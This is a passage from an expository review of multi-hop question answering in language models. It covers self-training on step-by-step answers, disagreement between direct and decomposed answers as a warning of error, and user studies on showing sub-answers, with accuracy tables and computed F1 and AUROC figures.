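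Current models also compose remembered facts far better than the small ones. Gemini 3 Pro immediately answered 46% of difficult two-hop questions, so the small models' near-zero scores do not represent a limit for all transformers. The small experiments can show which conditions are sufficient to produce a gap. They suggest that a large model should be more likely to answer a composed question correctly if the second fact often occurs in sentences that describe the bridge entity without naming it. This could partly explain why GPT-4o did so much better when the bridge was a country than when it was a year, but nobody has counted such sentences in its training text.

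### Training a model on its own step-by-step answers

If a model can answer the parts of a multi-hop question, it can supply its own training material for the whole. *Compositional Self-Improvement* describes this method for Qwen3.5 models with 2, 4 and 9 billion parameters. The researchers first trained each model on single-hop questions from MuSiQue. The model then answered the sub-questions of a composed question in order, and the researchers used its final answer as the training target for the composed question. They did this for two-hop, three-hop and four-hop questions in turn, without using the reference answers to those questions.

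All three models became better at answering composed questions directly from the supplied passages. Models trained on their own direct answers made little progress, so the benefit came from the step-by-step answers, not just from seeing more composed questions. Scores on four-hop questions rose while the models were still training on two- and three-hop questions. These results are good evidence that lack of practice causes part of the gap in current models, although the passages may allow shortcuts and the experiment doesn't test composition from memory.

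The method depends on getting the parts right. In the first round, only 45% of the answers the smallest model produced for itself were correct, compared with 65% for the largest, and the smallest model improved least. Most of the errors occurred at the final step.

*Latent Reasoning with Supervised Thinking States* (2026) addresses the problem by training the model's internal reasoning. It reports higher accuracy than other latent-reasoning methods on its tasks, which include two-hop questions, and faster answers than with written reasoning.

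Practice at combining knowledge helps most with the knowledge that was practised. In another experiment from *Compositional Self-Improvement*, the smallest Qwen model learned 119 single commands for processing text, then practised combining most of them into longer programs. It wrote 88% of new programs correctly when it had practised combining all the commands in them, 73% when there was one command it had learned only on its own, and 46% when it had learned all of them only on their own. This is the same dependence on practice as in the invented biographies, though much milder, and it is not latent composition because the model writes out every command.

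## Disagreement between direct and step-by-step answers as a sign of error

Nearly all the measurements described so far compare a model's answers with reference answers. Someone who asks a model a real question has no reference answer, but can still compare the model's direct answer with the one it reaches by answering the sub-questions.

If the decomposition is sound and the question has only one correct answer, the direct and step-by-step answers can't both be right when they differ. A model that answers 1994 to the Guns N' Roses question but gets 1999 from the sub-questions has made a mistake somewhere. Matching answers may also be wrong, but that is less likely, because a model that is guessing may not make the same guess twice.

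Disagreement between a model's direct and step-by-step answers is most informative when its steps are reliable and its errors change with the form of the question. False alarms occur only when the direct answer is correct but the step-by-step answer is wrong, and a wrong direct answer goes unnoticed only when the steps lead to the same mistake.

### Three ways of asking

Madhwal and colleagues tested this idea on nine language models, using 1,433 questions from six sets. Two of the sets are HotpotQA and MuSiQue. Another, Bamboogle, comes from the study by Press and colleagues that introduced the compositionality gap. The others are Mintaka, CRAG and FRAMES. Six of the models are open-weight, with between 7 and 72 billion parameters, and the other three are GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash. All of them answered closed-book, in three ways:

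1. For a direct answer, the model saw only the composed question and had to reply with a single line.
2. In the one-prompt version, the model received the whole list of sub-questions and answered them in order in one reply. This prompt also included a few solved examples.
3. In the separate-call version, each call contained one sub-question with the earlier answers filled in. A last call showed the model the original question and its chain of answers, and asked for a final answer based only on that chain.

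A language model wrote the decompositions, or converted them from existing annotations, and the researchers checked every one by hand. A disagreement should therefore come from the tested model's answers rather than from a faulty decomposition.

### The changing value of a supplied decomposition

The table gives accuracy for six of the nine models on two of the question sets.

| Percentage correct | Bamboogle, direct | Bamboogle, one prompt | Bamboogle, separate calls | MuSiQue, direct | MuSiQue, one prompt | MuSiQue, separate calls |
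|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 12.2 | 37.4 | 32.8 | 11.7 | 13.5 | 15.2 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 31.7 | 58.5 | 61.0 | 23.0 | 25.9 | 26.2 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 45.5 | 72.4 | 68.3 | 24.5 | 34.0 | 31.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 83.7 | 75.6 | 80.5 | 37.2 | 37.6 | 35.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85.4 | 87.0 | 86.9 | 47.5 | 52.5 | 45.5 |
| GPT-5.1 | 84.6 | 87.8 | 87.0 | 53.9 | 54.3 | 46.1 |

On Bamboogle, the sub-questions raised the open-weight models' scores substantially, by up to 29 points for Qwen2.5-72B. The solved examples can't be the main reason, because separate calls without them helped about as much. The same model gained only 3 points on MuSiQue. It probably lacked many of the facts needed there, which a list of sub-questions doesn't supply.

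GPT-5.1 and the two Gemini models gained little or nothing, and separate calls lowered GPT-5.1's score on MuSiQue by almost 8 points. One possible reason is that a model answering an isolated sub-question can't use the rest of the original question to work out which person or place the sub-question refers to.

Madhwal and colleagues suggest that the strongest models have internalized the necessary chains of reasoning. A simpler explanation is that these models had already written out the steps before giving their "direct" answers. GPT-5.1 could do this because it ran at medium reasoning effort. Direct answers averaged 199 output tokens across all models, far more than a one-line reply needs. The difference between the open-weight models and GPT-5.1 may therefore depend less on size than on whether the model could reason first. Running GPT-5.1 with its reasoning turned off would help separate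 the effects of size and reasoning.

Wei, Lawrie and colleagues (2022) had earlier found, in *When Do Decompositions Help for Machine Reading?*, that supplied decompositions lost their advantage for a different reason, fine-tuning on multi-hop questions. They tested T5, UnifiedQA and a similar transformer called BART on questions with passages. A model that had never trained on multi-hop questions did better when it went through the sub-questions. Answering directly became better after fine-tuning on 100 to 250 multi-hop questions for UnifiedQA and 250 to 500 for T5. With the full training set, no method of adding decompositions beat ordinary fine-tuning.

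Wei and colleagues also examined 50 errors that the untrained step-by-step method made on HotpotQA. In 40% of them, a wrong intermediate answer made the final answer wrong. Another 18% were mistakes at the last step, and the remaining 42% were due to invalid or missing annotations, such as an accepted name that the dataset did not list.

Small recent models still benefit from answering step by step when they have trained only on single-hop questions. In the first round of *Compositional Self-Improvement*, step-by-step answers to two-hop MuSiQue questions were correct more often than direct ones, by 16 percentage points for the 2-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model and 12 points for the 9-billion-parameter one. The comparison is approximate because the two sets of answers were filtered differently. After three rounds of training on step-by-step answers, the 4- and 9-billion-parameter models did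 better on four-hop questions by answering directly than the untrained versions did with the sub-questions.

### Declining to answer

Supplying the sub-questions in one prompt hardly changed GPT-5.1's accuracy but changed many of its answers. On MuSiQue, its direct answer agreed with the one-prompt answer on 64.9% of questions and with the separate-call answer on 59.7%. On Bamboogle, both figures were close to 89%.

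The researchers used these disagreements to decide when the system should decline to answer, a method they call disagreement-based abstention. If the direct and step-by-step answers mean the same thing, the system gives the direct answer. Otherwise it replies "I don't know".

GPT-5.1's results on the 123 Bamboogle questions show how the rule works with the one-prompt version. The counts below follow from the published percentages.

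| Number of questions | Direct answer wrong | Direct answer right | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers differ, so the system declines | 12 | 2 | 14 |
| Answers match, so the system answers | 7 | 102 | 109 |
| Total | 19 | 104 | 123 |

Here the aim is to detect wrong direct answers. Precision is the share of declined questions on which the direct answer was wrong, and recall is the share of wrong direct answers that the rule caught:

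precision = 12 / 14 = 0.86

recall = 12 / 19 = 0.63

F1 = 2 × 0.86 × 0.63 / (0.86 + 0.63) = 0.73

The system now answers 109 questions instead of 123 and gets 102 right. Its accuracy on the questions it answers rises from 84.6% to 93.6%, but it gives two fewer correct answers.

There are so few errors that small changes in the counts affect F1 noticeably. Another table in the study gives the ratio of correct answers with agreement to correct answers with disagreement as 20.2, which implies about five false alarms instead of two. F1 would then fall to 0.55.

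### Simpler warnings

A method that takes less compute is to show the model its answer and ask whether it is sure. On Bamboogle, this caught about 7 of GPT-5.1's 19 errors and rejected about 4 correct answers, for an F1 of 0.47. The next table compares the two methods on all six sets, again using the one-prompt version. The last column gives the newly calculated F1 of a system that declines every question. Such a system has a recall of 1 and a precision equal to the share of direct answers that are wrong.

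| GPT-5.1 | Direct answers right (%) | F1, disagreement | F1, "Are you sure?" | F1, declining everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bamboogle | 84.6 | 0.73 | 0.47 | 0.27 |
| Mintaka | 86.2 | 0.43 | 0.42 | 0.24 |
| HotpotQA | 73.7 | 0.70 | 0.51 | 0.42 |
| FRAMES | 72.4 | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.43 |
| CRAG | 65.0 | 0.53 | 0.66 | 0.52 |
| MuSiQue | 53.9 | 0.66 | 0.38 | 0.63 |

Disagreement between direct and step-by-step answers is clearly a better warning of error than asking the model whether it is sure on Bamboogle and HotpotQA. It is a worse warning on CRAG, where its F1 is almost the same as for a system that never answers. On about 34 of the 57 CRAG questions that GPT-5.1 got wrong, the sub-questions led it to the same wrong answer. The two methods catch different errors on CRAG, and declining to answer when either one gives a warning raises F1 to 0.75.

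F1 is even less informative for weak models. Qwen3-8B gets 88% of MuSiQue questions wrong, so declining every question would score 0.94, higher than the 0.91 it scores with the disagreement rule. Madhwal and colleagues therefore also report AUROC, which depends less on how common errors are. For a yes-or-no warning, AUROC is the average of the share of wrong answers declined and the share of right answers kept, so a system that declines everything scores 0.5. On MuSiQue, Qwen3-8B scores 0.65 with the disagreement rule and 0.64 when asked whether it is sure, so the rule has almost no advantage. For GPT-5.1 on Bamboogle, the scores are 0.81 and 0.66, which confirms the rule's benefit there.

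Llama-3.3-70B has some of the best results, with an F1 of 0.92 and an AUROC of 0.91 on Bamboogle. But its step-by-step answers are much more accurate than its direct ones, so the rule in effect checks a poor answer against a better one. The rule lets the system answer 59 of the 123 questions, about 52 of them correctly. Always taking the step-by-step answer would give 89 right answers and 34 wrong ones, so the rule is preferable only if a wrong answer does much more harm than no answer.

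For strong models, asking the same question repeatedly may work just as well. Madhwal and colleagues collected seven direct answers to each question and declined to answer if none appeared at least four times. This caught few errors, with an F1 of 0.26 for GPT-5.1 on Bamboogle. Requiring six or seven matching answers worked much better. Averaged over Bamboogle, FRAMES and MuSiQue, this stricter threshold gave Gemini 2.5 Pro an F1 of 0.67, compared with 0.61 for the disagreement rule, and an AUROC of 0.76, compared with 0.73. The researchers chose the threshold that gave the best F1 on the same questions, which favours repetition. Still, the result suggests that much of the signal in a strong model comes from answers that are unstable in general, rather than from trouble joining facts. For Llama-3.3-70B, the disagreement rule scored much higher than repetition, at 0.89 to 0.67.

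The disagreement rule also uses many more tokens than a direct answer, which took 833 on average, including the prompt. Asking the model whether it was sure raised the total to 1.26 times that. The disagreement rule took 5.64 times as many tokens as a direct answer with one prompt and 5.89 times as many with separate calls, and collecting seven direct answers took 6.51 times as many. Most of the rule's extra tokens are input. Its output was only about 2.5 to 2.7 times that of a direct answer, so the price rises less where providers charge less for input than for output.

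### Errors the rule misses or can't correct

Comparing direct and step-by-step answers misses errors that the model repeats in both. Other methods that compare a model's own answers have the same weakness. Eryılmaz, Bahn and colleagues (2026), in *Answer Disagreement Detects Unreliable Large Language Model Responses in Medical Question Answering*, tested seven open-weight models and found that disagreement among repeated answers was a useful warning but missed confident errors that a model repeated each time. They consider these the most worrying errors in medicine, and recommend using disagreement to decide which answers need checking, never to certify that an answer is correct.

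Comparing answers from different models may catch some errors that a single model repeats. *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) reports that when a model keeps giving the same answer, other models disagree with it more often if the answer is wrong. The comparison would miss a mistake that the models share, such as one common in their training text.

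When the disagreement rule flags a possible error, it doesn't show which answer to trust. For their two strongest models, Madhwal and colleagues sorted the disagreements by which answer was right.

| Percentage of disagreements | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Both answers wrong | 67.1 | 66.5 |
| Only the step-by-step answer right | 15.3 | 16.7 |
| Only the direct answer right | 17.6 | 16.7 |

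When both answers are wrong, the warning counts as correct because declining to answer was the right decision. Switching to the step-by-step answer would not have helped in these cases, and across all disagreements it would have lost about as many correct answers as it gained.

In one of these cases, GPT-5.1 was asked for the area of the most populous city in Punjab. It answered 159 km² directly and 1,772 km² after identifying the city as Lahore, while the reference answer is 310 km². The 1,772 km² figure is the area of Lahore District, so the disagreement may partly come from the question, which doesn't say which boundary to use.

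Some false alarms occur when the model answers the whole question correctly but gets a part wrong. Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly gave 5 August 1948 as the birth date of the artist who did the cover art for *The Savage Frontier*. When asked who the artist was, it named Keith Parkinson instead of Larry Elmore, so its step-by-step answer was Parkinson's birth date. The rule discards the correct answer because the model can't reproduce it step by step. A user who wants only the date loses a correct answer, but one who also needs to know why it is correct gets a useful warning.

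The rule also needs a sound decomposition, which a user with a new question would have to write or get from a model. Madhwal and colleagues had Qwen2.5-72B write decompositions and checked 120 of them, of which 103 (85.8%) were valid. The 14% that were faulty could be a serious problem for a strong model. GPT-5.1's direct and step-by-step answers disagreed on only 11% of Bamboogle questions, so if every faulty decomposition caused a disagreement, they would cause more disagreements than the model's own errors. But a stronger model would probably write better decompositions, and some faulty ones would still lead to the right answer.

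Faults are also easy to overlook. The study illustrates its method with the question of which founding member of the European Union has the northernmost capital. The last sub-question is which city is northernmost, so the printed steps end with a city instead of a country.

*Decompose and Compare Consistency* (Yang, Yan and Agrawal, 2024) tested an earlier version of the idea on three models that answer questions about images, using decompositions that nobody had checked. One model wrote the sub-questions and the tested model answered them. Then either the tested model or a separate language model used these answers to work out a final answer. The researchers labelled the tested model's direct answer reliable if it matched this final answer.

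For InternVL, the strongest of the three models, the best version of this method gave the wrong label on 26.8% of questions, averaged over six tasks. A threshold on the probability the model assigned to its answer gave the wrong label on 27.6%. The method had a larger advantage for the two weaker models, beating the best alternative by 3 and 5 points. Yang and colleagues tried several versions of their method, and a different one worked best for each model, so these differences probably overstate the advantage a user could expect from a version chosen in advance.

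### Showing people the sub-answers

Sub-answers can also help a person judge an answer without any fixed rule. Xie, Wiegreffe and Riedl (2022) tested this with a small T5 model in *Calibrating Trust of Multi-Hop Question Answering Systems with Decompositional Probes*. They fine-tuned the model on HotpotQA's composed questions, but not on sub-questions, and gave it only the relevant paragraphs. They checked its answers by hand and found that it answered 85% of the sub-questions correctly when it got the composed question right, and 64% when it got it wrong. The sub-answers were therefore some evidence of whether the final answer was correct.

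Xie and colleagues tested whether people could use that information by asking 50 participants to predict whether the model's answers to composed questions were correct. They chose 100 questions, half of which the model had answered correctly, so guessing would be right half the time. They divided the questions into five sets of 20 and the participants into five groups. Each group saw each set with a different combination of information, so nobody saw the same question twice.

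| Information shown with the composed question | Correct predictions (%) |
|---|---|
| The model's answer | 58.2 |
| The model's answer and the sub-questions | 56.6 |
| The model's answer, the sub-questions and its answers to them | 63.5 |
| The sub-questions and the model's answers to them | 53.1 |
| The relevant paragraphs, the sub-questions and the model's answers to them | 57.0 |

Participants did best when they saw the final answer together with the sub-questions and sub-answers, and the difference from every other condition was statistically significant. The sub-questions alone did not help. Showing the sub-answers without the final answer did not help either, perhaps because participants had nothing to compare them with.

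The improvement of about 5 points came from participants noticing more of the wrong answers. Participants who saw only the model's answer accepted about 34 of the 50 wrong answers, while those who also saw the sub-answers accepted about 28, which is still more than half. Both groups accepted about 41 or 42 of the 50 correct answers. These counts are calculated from the published accuracy and recall.

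Part of the benefit may have come from a clue that a real user wouldn't have. One composed question asks for the mother of the Texas businessman who co-founded the company Ignite! Learning. Its second sub-question is "Who is Neil Bush's mother?", which reveals the correct answer to the first. If the model had named someone else as the businessman, a participant could have spotted the mistake by reading the next question. That clue disappears when the second question uses the model's own first answer, as in a chain.

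The quality of the sub-questions also mattered. In the main experiment, a model wrote them using task-specific hints, and the researchers judged them to be of high quality. In a follow-up with 30 new participants and 60 of the questions, the researchers used sub-questions from three automatic systems that had no such hints. Participants predicted correctly 58.3% of the time with the best system's sub-questions, 57.7% with DecompRC's and 53.1% with the third system's. In the main experiment, people who saw no sub-questions scored 58.2%. The comparison is rough because the participants and some of the questions differed, but it gives no sign that these systems' sub-questions helped.
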